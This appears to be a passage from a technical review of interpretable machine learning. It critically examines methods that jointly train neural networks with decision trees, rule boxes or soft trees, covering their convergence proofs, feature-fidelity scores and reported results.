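They prove two propositions about minimising Q. Both involve an equilibrium, which is a pair (θ, ω) where changing θ alone or ω alone cannot lower Q.

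Proposition 1 concerns a procedure that alternates between a gradient step on θ and an exact search for the best tree. If Q is convex in θ for every tree, its gradient does not change too abruptly, and the steps are sufficiently small, then in the limit, changing only the network or only the tree cannot improve Q.

The proof has three steps:

1. A small enough gradient step lowers Q by at least a constant times the squared length of the gradient. Choosing the best tree cannot raise Q. (The proposition as printed chooses that tree for the previous weights, but the proof needs the current ones.)
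2. Q never increases and cannot be negative, so it must converge. The decreases therefore shrink to zero, and so does the gradient.
3. For a convex function, the distance from the minimum value is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the minimising weights. That second distance stays bounded, so Q approaches the lowest value it can reach for the current tree.

Proposition 2 covers the case where ω is also updated by gradient steps instead of by exact search. It assumes that Q is smooth and convex in θ and ω separately, and that Q curves downwards in some direction at every saddle point (a flat point that isn't a minimum). Under these assumptions, training converges to a local minimum that is also an equilibrium.

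A small example shows why Proposition 2 is stronger than Proposition 1. Suppose the tree has only one leaf, half the images are of class A and half of class B, and G can match any target. Q weights its two terms equally, so the blended target is (y + t)/2. If the leaf gives each class a probability of 0.5, the best G gives the true class 0.75, and Q is 1.125. With G fixed at that output, Q is the same for every choice of leaf probabilities, so this is an equilibrium. If the leaf instead gives A a probability of 1, the best G gives A a probability of 1 on A images and 0.5 on B images, and Q is only 0.693. Moving the leaf and G together from the first solution towards the second lowers Q, so the first is a saddle point. Proposition 1 allows training to end there, but Proposition 2 rules that out for almost any starting point.

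### How far the propositions apply

Both propositions treat the features as fixed, because Q contains only the two heads, but the method is meant to change the features. Even if every assumption held, the propositions would not establish whether the extractor F converges or learns features that suit a tree.

The assumptions about the network do not hold for the heads that Ali and colleagues trained, either. They note that Q is convex in θ if G is linear, but their G has two layers. A two-layer head might have two hidden neurons, one for a red crown and the other for a hooked beak, and add their outputs with weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons along with their output weights gives the same function and the same loss. If the loss were convex, the average of the two settings would do at least as well, but averaging reduces both output weights to zero, so the averaged head ignores the image.

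The proof of Proposition 1 also requires the label loss to grow without limit as the weights grow. Cross-entropy can fall instead if G already classifies every training image correctly. With two classes and a score difference of 2, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the weights of a linear head doubles the difference to 4 and reduces the loss to 0.018. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no minimum at any finite weights.

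Proposition 1 requires the best possible tree at every step. Ali and colleagues call this "typically impossible", but they think it is reasonable to assume that a good algorithm can get close. CART's greedy search could come close on many datasets, but it is not guaranteed to.

A better search would not close the gap, because the values CART stores in its leaves are not the ones that minimize the tree-matching loss Q. Q is linear in the tree's probabilities, so it is lowest when each leaf puts all its probability on a single class. Suppose two images reach a leaf, and G's outputs for them are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). CART stores the average, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which gives a loss of 1.044. Putting all the probability on the first class would lower the loss to 0.780.

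The average minimizes a different loss, ℓ(t, g), in which G's output is the target. The actual algorithm therefore uses different losses to fit the network to the tree and the tree to the network. As a result, refitting the tree can raise Q, which breaks the first step of the proof. In the one-leaf example, averaging moves the leaf from any starting point towards 0.5 for each class, the saddle point that Proposition 2 rules out.

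This probably helps the method, because a leaf with equal numbers of A and B images should assign A and B equal probabilities, and a tree that always predicts A with certainty would be misleading. But it means the algorithm does not minimise the function that the propositions describe.

A more basic problem with Proposition 2 is that it needs gradients for the tree's tests, and a hard tree has no useful ones. A soft tree has useful gradients, but its loss is generally not convex in its tests. The propositions make it plausible that alternating between the two heads can converge, but the case for two-head training has to rest on experiments.

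### Co-learning a network and a set of rules

Another way to deal with a tree's lack of gradients is to replace the tree during training with rules that have gradients. *Global explanations with decision rules* (Nanfack, Temple and Frénay, 2021) trains a network together with a set of boxes. Each box has a lower and an upper bound for every input feature, so it corresponds to a rule such as "if age is between 40 and 60 and blood pressure is above 150".

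Soft truncated Gaussian mixture analysis (STruGMA) makes the boxes trainable by putting a bell curve inside each one and fading it smoothly at the edges. The fade follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with a steepness of at least 20. At a steepness of 20, a point 0.1 inside an edge keeps 88% of its weight and a point 0.1 outside keeps 12%. Each class has two to four boxes, and the model classifies a point by comparing the classes' total densities there.

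Training alternates between the two models. The network trains for one epoch on a weighted sum of its label loss and its divergence from the boxes. The boxes then train for 100 gradient steps to fit the network's predictions on the training data. Nanfack and colleagues limit the network to one epoch at a time because the boxes could not keep up if the network changed faster.

They use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target. The target is the boxes' predictions, which are fixed while the network trains, so its entropy is constant and the gradient has the same form as in two-head training. However, they measure the divergence on artificial points drawn from the boxes, with ten times as many points as training examples. This trains the network to follow the rules even between the training examples, where there are no labels that could conflict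 with the rules.

The fixed weights of 2 and 1 in two-head training can let one term improve while the other gets worse. In the three-class example, a small step along the combined gradient lowers the label loss from 0.357 to 0.340 but raises the tree-matching loss from 0.983 to 0.991. Nanfack and colleagues instead use the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), an existing method that chooses the weights at every step to make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless that gradient is zero, a small enough step improves both terms.

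In the same example, applying MGDA to the class scores would weight the two terms equally. The resulting step raises the scores for A and B by equal amounts and lowers the score for C. This makes sense because the label and the tree disagree about B but both rule out C.

With MGDA, nobody has to choose the weights of the loss terms, which is hard to do well, but nobody can control the result either. If the network already matches the rules perfectly, the gradient of the divergence is zero. MGDA then gives the divergence all the weight, and the network stops learning from the labels, however many mistakes it still makes. With fixed weights, it would keep learning from them.

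After co-learning, Nanfack and colleagues fit a decision tree to the network's predictions. They tested the method on seven small tabular datasets. The table gives the averages over ten runs for trees that use the original input features:

| Dataset | Agreement, ordinary network | Agreement, co-learned network | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, co-learned network | Accuracy, tree trained on labels |
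|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 96.0% | 96.5% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| German credit | 77.3% | 81.5% | 74.8% | 75.7% | 71.1% |
| Ionosphere | 87.3% | 88.9% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| Magic gamma | 93.3% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Pima diabetes | 88.4% | 92.0% | 75.4% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| Waveform | 80.3% | 80.9% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| Wine | 89.2% | 89.7% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 87.8% |

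Agreement improved on all seven datasets, by 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points, and the network lost at most 2.3 points of accuracy. Several of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 3.4 points for German credit. On the gamma data, the co-learned network was less accurate than a tree trained directly on the labels, so there was no reason to use the network.

On five of the seven datasets, the trees that explained co-learned networks were less accurate than those that explained ordinary networks. Co-learning raised agreement mainly by making the network easier to imitate, not by finding a better tree. This is expected with this kind of loss, because the rules enter the network's training only as a target. Higher agreement alone therefore cannot show that two-head training improves the tree.

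One doctor reviewed nine rules that a variant of the method produced for heart disease and lung surgery. The variant's tree tested whether a patient fell within the learned bounds instead of testing the raw measurements. The doctor accepted seven of the rules and would have expected different attributes in the other two.

In co-learning, both models are trained on the original inputs, which don't change, so the rules don't have to adapt to changing features. This suits tables whose columns are already meaningful, but it means the method cannot produce better features. Nanfack and colleagues leave images to future work, although a shared representation is the main attraction of two-head training for images.

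### Joint training since 2025

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still describes surrogate models as simple models fitted to a given network. Several recent papers instead train the tree and the network together, though they use different kinds of tree.

Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) come closest to co-learning in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*. At each step, they first update a simple model, either linear or a soft tree, to match the network. They then use MGDA to update the network on both its prediction loss and its distance from the simple model. They report that this distance fell by more than 99% compared with their baselines, while accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

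The 99% reduction is in the squared difference between the two outputs, so the typical difference falls by 90%, for example from 0.2 to 0.02. The share of inputs on which both models predict the same class may improve much less, particularly if it was already high. Charalampakos and colleagues also need a simple model with gradients. The soft tree they describe tests weighted sums of the inputs, so it is both soft and oblique, which makes it harder to read.

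*A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025) applies joint training to finding defects in software. It penalizes differences between the predictor and the model that explains it, both in their outputs and in their internal features. Two-head training does not need the penalty on features because its heads share them.

A person can also supply the tree. In Chen and colleagues' system for editable explanations, users write or edit rules, which the system converts into an equivalent neural network. Gradient descent can then refine the thresholds without changing the user's structure. The system can also reorganise the tree, with a penalty that keeps it close to the user's version. In a preliminary study with 14 participants, people often asked for help with thresholds because they knew which attributes mattered but not where to set the cut-offs. A user's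 tree can add knowledge that the training data may lack, whereas CART can only summarise what G has learned.

*TreePIN²* (2026) uses a tree only to choose a network's starting weights. It turns each test into a pair of sigmoid units, one for each branch, and follows a path by combining units with ReLU(h + q − 1), where h measures how well the input matches the path so far and q measures how well it passes the next test. If h is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the result is 0.7, and if either is close to zero, so is the result. The network therefore begins as a soft copy of the tree. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights, including those that started at zero, so a unit that first tested one feature can later combine several. The loss has no term that keeps the network close to the tree, so the trained network may no longer resemble any small tree.

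## What the two-head experiments found

Ali and colleagues tested two-head training by training networks on class labels alone and comparing the learned features with human-annotated attributes, such as whether an animal is a carnivore. Adding the tree improved the match on all four datasets, though by less than the sparsity penalty did. The experiments provide much less evidence about how well the tree itself classifies images.

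### Four datasets with hidden attributes

The four datasets differ greatly in size and in how long training lasted:

| Dataset | Classes | Attributes | Training images | Test images | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aYahoo | 12 kinds of object and animal | 64 | 1,850 | 794 | about 12 |
| aPascal | 20 kinds of object and animal | 64 | 2,869 | 2,227 | about 12 |
| AwA2 | 50 kinds of animal | 85 | 26,125 | 11,197 | 2–4 |
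| CUB-200-2011 (CUB) | 200 bird species | 312 | 5,994 | 5,794 | 35–40 |

CUB contains the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used for concept bottleneck models. In AwA2, annotators assigned attributes to each class of animal rather than to each photograph, so all photographs of a class have the same attributes.

The extractor started from a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, so its features come partly from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and partly from the labels in the table. This doesn't favour any variant of the method, since they all began with the same weights, but the results don't show that 1,850 photographs are enough to learn such features from scratch.

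Training stopped at the second epoch in which accuracy on a validation set dropped, and the results come from the last epoch before the drop. This rule and the choice of bit width both relied on validation accuracy without using the attribute labels, so both would work in a real application where nobody has annotated the attributes.

If each network's accuracy determines when its training stops, two networks can end up with different amounts of training, and fidelity changes as training continues. In the first version of the preprint, Ali and colleagues plotted fidelity by epoch for aYahoo and aPascal. It rose steadily with two-head training but not with the alternatives. They consider this an advantage because someone without attribute labels can't measure fidelity and has to decide when to stop training without it.

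### How feature fidelity works

The score is built on F1, which measures how well one yes-or-no variable matches another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have a red crown, and a feature is on for 80 birds, 60 of which have one. The feature's precision is 60/80 = 0.75, and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67.

Accuracy would be a poor metric here because a feature that is always off would be correct for 90% of these birds without detecting any red crowns.

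Feature fidelity extends F1 to whole sets of features and attributes:

1. Turn the rounded features into yes-or-no indicators, two for each level of each feature.
2. For each attribute, find the indicator with the highest F1, and average these values over the attributes. The negation of an indicator also counts as a match, because it doesn't matter whether a feature is on for red crowns or for their absence.
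3. Do the same in the other direction, finding the best attribute for each indicator, and average over the indicators.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Ali and colleagues multiply the result by 100. The first version used only the average over attributes, so its scores are not comparable with those from June 2021.

### How high unrelated features can score

The baseline for F1 is above zero. If a share p of the images has an attribute, an indicator that is on for every image has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For an attribute present in a tenth of the images, that is 0.18. For one present in half of them, it is 0.67, the same as for the fairly good red-crown detector above. A coin toss is equally uninformative but would get only 0.5 for the second attribute.

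An indicator can easily be constant. For example, if feature 17 is never at level 11 in the test images, the indicator for "feature 17 is not at level 11" is always on.

Fidelity scores from different datasets can't be compared directly, because the attributes differ in how common they are. In the first version, Ali and colleagues compared their method with a network built as a soft tree, among others. That network classified only 6.5% of the AwA2 images correctly, but its fidelity was 45.2, higher than any method achieved on the CUB bird images. On CUB, its accuracy was 7.3% and its fidelity was 17.0, about what a constant indicator would get for attributes present in a tenth of the images.

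Averaging over the indicators also keeps the score of unrelated features above zero. With four-bit features whose 16 levels are equally common, half the indicators are on for 1/16 of the images and the other half for 15/16. If an attribute is absent from 90% of images and unrelated to these features, the F1 between its absence and the two kinds of indicator is 0.12 and 0.92, which averages 0.52. Combining this with the 0.18 from the other direction gives a fidelity of 0.27, so unrelated features could score about 27 on the published scale for attributes like this one.

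Searching for the best match raises the floor further. On CUB, 512 four-bit features produce 16,384 indicators, and the score uses only the best one for each attribute. Features and attributes both tend to follow the species, and with only 200 species, some indicators can match an attribute well by luck. If features and attributes varied randomly from photograph to photograph, the search would add little, because the luck would average out over thousands of photographs.

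Suppose 20 species have an attribute, and each of the 8,192 indicators that a feature is at a given level is on for 12 species chosen at random. The chance that a given indicator shares at least six species with the attribute is about 1 in 3,400, so around two of the 8,192 will do so by chance. Sharing six species gives an F1 of 2 × 6/(12 + 20) = 0.375. Real features and annotations vary within a species, which should make such matches weaker. Shuffling the attributes among the species and recomputing the score would measure how much chance contributes to it.

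Networks with the same number of features and bits get the same number of chances, so the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

### What sparsity and the tree each add

The main comparison in the June 2021 version adds the parts of the method one at a time. It starts with a quantised network trained on class labels, then adds the L1 penalty, then the tree. The last column compares the accuracy of the full method with that of the quantised network:

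| Dataset | Fidelity, quantised network | Fidelity with L1 | Fidelity with L1 and tree | Share of gain from L1 | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 40.22 | 41.82 | 42.58 | 68% | −0.26 |
| aYahoo | 55.75 | 59.20 | 61.46 | 60% | −1.22 |
| AwA2 | 80.32 | 83.31 | 84.67 | 69% | −0.82 |
| aPascal | 56.30 | 59.80 | 61.72 | 65% | +0.29 |

The full method raises fidelity by 2.4 to 5.7 points, and the tree accounts for 0.8 to 2.3 of them. Most of the improvement comes from a one-line penalty that doesn't require a tree.

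Accuracy hardly changes. There are about 15 more mistakes on the CUB test images, 10 more on aYahoo and 92 more on AwA2, and six fewer on aPascal. Only the change on AwA2 is clearly larger than the chance variation from which images ended up in the test set. At an accuracy of about 95%, that variation is roughly 0.2 percentage points for each network on AwA2, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 for similarly accurate networks on aYahoo.

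The same pattern appears in the first version, which used 1,024 four-bit features on every dataset and refitted the tree at every batch. Adding the tree raised the score with L1 by 2.5 to 3.5 points, and the L1 penalty accounted for 46% to 73% of the total gain. The tree's contribution is small, but it was positive on all four datasets under both designs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

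The shares credited to the tree and the penalty would probably change if the tree were added first, because their effects may overlap. The random-mask experiment in the first version partly tests this. Its no-penalty setting, which left only the tree, gave a worse match than a moderate penalty did. The tree therefore can't replace sparsity, but the experiment doesn't show how much the tree achieves without it.

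Sparsity may also improve the score by bringing an indicator's frequency closer to the attribute's. If two variables are on for shares a and b of the images, their F1 can be at most 2 min(a, b) / (a + b). An indicator that is on for 1/16 of the images can therefore reach at most 0.77 for an attribute present in a tenth of them, even if every image it picks out has the attribute. If the penalty turns a feature off for 90% of images, the indicator for "not off" is on for a tenth of them and could reach 1. Some of the gain from L1 may come from this closer match in frequency, which would still make the features easier to name.

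### Does the tree need more training?

The tree term had little time to affect training on AwA2, where perhaps only one to three trees influenced the June 2021 network. Yet the tree added 1.36 points on AwA2 and only 0.76 on CUB, where training lasted about ten times as many epochs.

Counting epochs exaggerates the contrast, because an epoch on AwA2 contains 26,125 images. One to three epochs with a tree use 26,000 to 78,000 images, counting repeats, which is at least as many as the roughly 20,000 on aYahoo. But training on AwA2 lacks repeated refitting, so it should have gained very little if the benefit depended on the tree and the features gradually adapting to each other. The datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but the results are at least as consistent with a simpler explanation, that the tree helps by softening the labels.

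Ordinary label smoothing and targets made from the network's own earlier predictions would also soften the labels. A fair test would train three networks with the same L1 penalty, one with the tree's probabilities, one with evenly smoothed labels and one with its own earlier predictions. If all three had the same fidelity, the tree's yes-or-no tests would not be responsible for the improvement. The comparison in the table can't show whether the tests are responsible, because its network without a tree learns from unsoftened labels.

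### Comparison with other image classifiers

In the first version, Ali and colleagues also compared their method with eight existing ones, some of them tree-shaped networks and others designed to find the informative parts of an image. They gave each a final layer of 1,024 features, rounded to four bits, so that every method had the same number of chances to match an attribute.

Two-head training had the highest fidelity on all four datasets. But a quantised network with L1 and no tree also beat every competitor that worked from uncropped images:

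| Dataset | Best competitor, uncropped images | Quantised network with L1 | Two-head training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 28.1 | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| aYahoo | 37.3 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| AwA2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| aPascal | 37.6 | 39.7 | 43.2 |

ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, was the only competing method to beat the L1 network. It reached 31.0 on CUB using boxes that people had drawn around the birds, but this was still below two-head training. These results are unsurprising because the competing methods were not trained to have sparse features. The comparison supports the combination of rounding, sparsity and a tree more strongly than it supports the tree alone.

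These scores average over attributes only, which makes them easier to interpret than the later ones. In the abstract of the published version, Ali and colleagues describe the learned features as "highly correlated" with the attributes. That seems generous for the birds in CUB, where two-head training has an average F1 of 0.32. If an indicator had that value for both precision and recall, about two-thirds of the images it picked out would lack the attribute. Some attributes surely have much better matches than others, but the average doesn't show which.

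Ali and colleagues also varied the representation, from 256 to 1,024 features and from two to eight bits. Two-head training had higher fidelity than the plain quantised network at every setting, with similar accuracy. At the largest setting, however, there are 524,288 indicators to choose from when computing the score, but only 794 images in the aYahoo test set, so the scores there must include many chance matches for both networks.

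### A soft tree as the only head

Ali and colleagues also tried a more direct design, a soft tree with sigmoid tests on the quantised representation and no neural head beside it. They trained the whole model on the class labels.

Accuracy fell sharply. In the June 2021 version, this model correctly classified 39.04% of the images on CUB, 58.24% on aYahoo, 52.09% on AwA2 and 47.65% on aPascal. In the first version, the same kind of model reached 35.75% on CUB, compared with 85.15% for the quantised network with a neural head.

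The features also didn't become more recognisable. In the first version, the soft tree's fidelity was below that of the plain quantised network on every dataset, by 2.2 points on CUB, 2.7 on aYahoo, 9.3 on AwA2 and 9.2 on aPascal. Sending every gradient through a tree doesn't by itself produce features that people would name. Keeping a neural head that can learn the task and letting the tree adjust its targets seems to help more.

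The result is weak evidence against soft trees in general. Telling apart the 12 aYahoo classes takes only 12 leaves, so a shortage of leaves probably doesn't explain the 58% accuracy. The extractor also started from good ImageNet features. Training this tree may have gone badly, and other ways of training a tree by gradient descent might do much better.

When the soft tree is the only head, the reported accuracy is the tree's. With two-head training, it is almost certainly the neural head's, since it stays so close to that of a network without a tree, so these figures also shouldn't be read as a comparison between two trees. The gap of more than 40 points on the birds shows that two-head training preserves a good neural classifier, but the CART tree beside it might be no better than the soft tree.

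### The missing results for the tree itself

The preprint reports one accuracy for each method, but it doesn't separately report the CART tree's accuracy, its depth, or how often it agrees with the neural head. Anyone who wants to use the tree as a readable classifier needs all three. The tree might need hundreds of leaves to be accurate, and one short enough to read might often be wrong. If the tree often disagreed with the neural head, it would explain the network's predictions poorly, however good its features were.

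High fidelity can't fill this gap, because the score doesn't involve the tree. It counts an attribute as matched if any indicator in the representation corresponds to it, whether or not the tree tests that feature. An ideal tree for the birds has only 199 tests, but a match can come from any of 16,384 indicators. The tree may never use the feature that best matches "red crown", and its root may test a feature that matches no attribute.

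A simple experiment would largely settle how much the tree term helps. One would freeze the three extractors from the main comparison (quantised, with L1, and with L1 and the tree), fit a CART tree of the same depth to each, and measure accuracy and agreement on the test images. If two-head training makes features more suitable for single-feature tests, the tree fitted to the third extractor should be the best of the three. The experiment needs only one CART run per extractor, which is little work compared with training the networks.

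### Attributes that the labels don't determine

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that learning attributes from class labels is ambiguous. Even a perfect tree would not remove this ambiguity, which can be severe. Suppose, for example, that eight classes each have a different combination of three yes-or-no attributes. A tree that tests the attributes one after another classifies everything correctly at depth three.

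There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight combinations to the eight classes. Each assignment gives three features that identify every class and allow a perfect tree of depth three. Reordering the features or swapping yes and no gives 3! × 2³ = 48 versions of the same set, so there are 40,320/48 = 840 different sets. People would recognise one of them. All 840 give the same accuracy, tree size and average path length, so the recognisable set has no advantage under either the label loss or the tree.

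In practice, the images favour it. An extractor can learn a feature for "has wings" from a shape that many pictures share, but to group goats with mugs and aeroplanes it has to memorise several unrelated shapes. Pretraining on ImageNet probably strengthens this bias towards visible similarities. The bias helps less with attributes that can't be seen directly, such as whether an animal eats meat, and it can favour the wrong visible feature if a background always accompanies a class.

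If people labelled one of the three attributes for all eight classes, the choice would narrow from 840 sets to 72. Labelling a second attribute would narrow it to eight.

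## Training the tree itself by gradient descent

When Ali and colleagues used a soft tree as the only head, it classified just 39% of the bird images correctly. But other soft trees have worked well on learned features, so producing a tree that a person can read is harder than producing an accurate one.

### How a soft tree makes a prediction

Each inner node n of a soft tree computes a score fₙ, usually a weighted sum of all the features plus a constant. A sigmoid turns the score into the share of the input that goes left:

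dₙ = σ(fₙ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−fₙ)).

The rest, 1 − dₙ, goes right. A score of 0 splits the input evenly, and a score of 2 sends 88% of it left. The weight μ of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and these weights add up to 1. If leaf 1 gives class y a probability of π₁(y), and so on, the tree's prediction is

P(y) = μ₁π₁(y) + μ₂π₂(y) + μ₃π₃(y) + …

For example, take a tree of depth two. The root sends 0.7 of an image left, the node on the left sends 0.8 of what it receives left, and the node on the right sends 0.4 left:

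| Leaf | Path weight | Leaf's probability for class A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Left, right | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.028 |
| Right, left | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| Right, right | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The tree gives class A a probability of 0.61. A hard tree with the same tests would use only the first leaf and give it 0.9.

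### How the gradient reaches the features

Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, used soft trees as heads on convolutional networks and trained the two together. They show that the derivative of the loss with respect to a node's score is

dₙ × A_right − (1 − dₙ) × A_left,

where A_left is the fraction of the true class's probability that comes from leaves on the node's left side, and A_right is the fraction from its right side.

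Suppose the image above belongs to class A, so the loss is −log 0.61 = 0.494. The two left-hand leaves contribute 0.532 of the 0.61, so at the root A_left is 0.872 and A_right is 0.128. The derivative of the loss with respect to the root's score is 0.7 × 0.128 − 0.3 × 0.872 = −0.172. The same formula gives −0.129 for the left node and −0.047 for the right node. All three derivatives are negative, so gradient descent raises the scores, which shifts more of the image's probability to the leaves that favour class A.

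The scores depend on the features, so backpropagation can continue into the extractor F. If feature 17 has a weight of 2 at the root, −1 at the left node and 0 at the right node, the derivative of the loss with respect to that feature is 2 × (−0.172) + (−1) × (−0.129), or about −0.22. Because this is negative, gradient descent adjusts F to raise feature 17 on this image.

Kontschieder and colleagues fit the leaves without gradient descent. With the tests fixed, finding the best leaf probabilities is a convex problem, which they solve at the start of each epoch with a simple voting rule. For each training image, they divide one vote for its true class among the leaves, in proportion to how much each leaf contributed to the tree's probability for that class. For the image above, the first leaf would get 0.504/0.61 = 0.83 of the vote. They then convert each leaf's votes into probabilities. Twenty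 rounds of this were enough in all their experiments.

Replacing the last layer of LeNet5 with ten trees of depth five reduced the error on MNIST from 0.9% to 0.7%. On ImageNet, replacing the three output layers of a modified GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network, with three forests of ten trees each reduced the top-5 error from 10.02% to 7.84%. Top-5 error is the share of images whose true class is not among the five the model rates most probable.

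Some of that gain may come from averaging, since the 7.84% is for all three forests combined, and combining classifiers usually reduces error. Still, the result shows that a large image network can train well with a soft tree head, so the low accuracy in Ali and colleagues' experiment probably comes from their particular tree or its training.

The ImageNet forests are far too large to read. There are 30 trees of depth 15, each with 32,767 tests, and each test uses 500 features. *The Tree Ensemble Layer* (2020) also combines many trees. Replacing the dense layers of convolutional networks with its soft trees cut the test loss by between 7% and 53% on three image datasets, with an eighth of the parameters. Both papers show that trees can be good network layers, but neither produces a single tree that a person could read.

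### Distilling a network into a soft tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a single soft tree and aimed to make its decisions explainable. Their tree tests the pixels directly instead of a learned representation. Each node has one weight per pixel, so a reader can view its weights as an image. For instance, one node near the bottom of an MNIST tree tests for the strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8.

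A convolutional network classified 99.21% of the MNIST test digits correctly. A soft tree of depth eight reached 94.45% when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions. This distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network. It helped less on a letter-recognition dataset, where it raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the networks it was distilled from.

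The tree predicts from the single leaf with the largest path weight. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then involve all 255 tests instead of eight. The training loss suits this choice because it averages the cross-entropies of the individual leaves, weighted by path weight. For the image in the depth-two example, this gives 0.782, while the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.494. A leaf with a bad prediction adds to the loss even if the others compensate for it, so sending an image to one good leaf reduces this loss more.

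Frosst and Hinton also had to stop nodes from sending everything one way. The derivative of a sigmoid is d(1 − d), which is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.001 when a node sends 99.9% of an image left. Such a node hardly learns, and the branch on its right receives almost nothing to learn from. They therefore add a penalty at each node,

−λ (½ log α + ½ log(1 − α)),

where α is the average share that goes right, over all the images that reach the node. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split, 1.20 for a 90–10 split and 3.45 for a 99.9–0.1 split.

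An even split makes less sense near the leaves, where a node may have to separate a common class from a rare one. Frosst and Hinton therefore halve the penalty at each level down the tree. Deeper nodes also see fewer images per batch, so Frosst and Hinton average α over more batches for those nodes. Both changes improved accuracy. However, the penalty depends only on the average split, so a node can minimize it by sending every image left or right with equal probability, which doesn't separate any classes. Only the classification loss encourages decisive tests.

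### What hardening costs

A soft tree uses every leaf for every prediction, and its tests are usually oblique. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore call soft trees black boxes and consider them closer to neural networks than to trees.

Hardening a soft tree makes each input follow a single path again. It replaces each sigmoid with a test that sends the whole input left if the score is positive and right otherwise. According to Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, this lowers accuracy considerably and gives a worse tree than training a hard one directly.

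Hardening a soft tree can change its prediction, even when the tree has only one test. Suppose the test sends an image to the first leaf with weight 0.6 and to the second with weight 0.4, and the leaves give class A probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9. The soft tree gives A a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6. The hardened tree uses only the first leaf, which has the larger weight, and gives A a probability of 0.4. If the only classes are A and B, the prediction changes from A to B.

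Choosing the leaf with the largest path weight, as Frosst and Hinton do, can select a different leaf from hardening the tree. Suppose the root sends 0.6 of the weight left and the next node divides that evenly, so each left-hand leaf gets 0.3. If the node on the right sends 0.9 of its 0.4 to one leaf, that leaf gets 0.36 and is chosen, although the root sent more weight left. The explanation would then include a step that goes against the root's test.

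The gap shrinks as the tests become sharper. A common way to sharpen them is to divide each score by a temperature T before applying the sigmoid. A score of 0.85 sends 70% of an input left at T = 1 and more than 99.9% at T = 0.1. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, measured the effect on artificial data with two features and four classes, using soft trees with 63 oblique tests:

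| Temperature during training | Soft tree accuracy | Hardened tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

At a fixed temperature of 1, hardening the tree caused 145 extra mistakes on the 2,000 test points. When Moayyedi and Yang gradually lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01, hardening caused only one extra mistake. Starting at 0.01 kept the gap between the soft and hardened trees small but made the soft tree less accurate, because sigmoids that steep have almost no gradient except very close to the boundary.

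*From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* studies the performance lost in hardening and describes the same trade-off, in which steeper sigmoids reduce that loss but make the soft tree harder to train. Its poster reports that hardening works well in practice for classification but less well for regression, where the tree predicts a number. In classification, a leaf's probabilities can change a lot without changing which class is most probable.

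Ordinary training can also sharpen the tests. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, many tests in Kontschieder and colleagues' forests still split an image's probability between both branches, but after 1,000 epochs most sent nearly all of it down one branch. Kontschieder and colleagues did not harden the forests, so it is unknown how much accuracy they would still lose. ProtoTree, an image classifier covered in the next section, loses almost no accuracy when hardened. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's warning thus seems too strong for trees trained with hardening in mind, although two artificial features are much easier to handle than a representation with hundreds.

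A hardened tree can also be pruned. Moayyedi and Yang remove tests whose weights are all close to zero, tests whose two leaves predict the same class, and branches that no input can reach. For example, no input can pass both x₁ + x₂ > 5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. They found many unreachable branches, since gradient descent does nothing to prevent contradictory tests. But the remaining tests are still oblique.

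### Soft binning, with a cut for each feature

*Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) builds the tree from single-feature tests. It divides each feature into bins at cut points that gradient descent can move. A feature with one cut c gives a soft stump, which sends a share σ((x − c)/τ) of the input to the upper bin, where x is the feature's value and τ is a temperature. For a cut at 0.5 and a value of 0.62, the upper bin gets 77% of the input at τ = 0.1 and over 99.99% at τ = 0.01.

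Each combination of bins is a leaf. A leaf's weight for an input is the product of the input's shares in the leaf's bins, and each leaf has its own class scores. Gradient descent learns the scores and the cuts together. If a cut moves outside the range of the data, every input falls in the same bin and the tree ignores that feature. This happened often in the experiments, so training prunes the tree to some extent.

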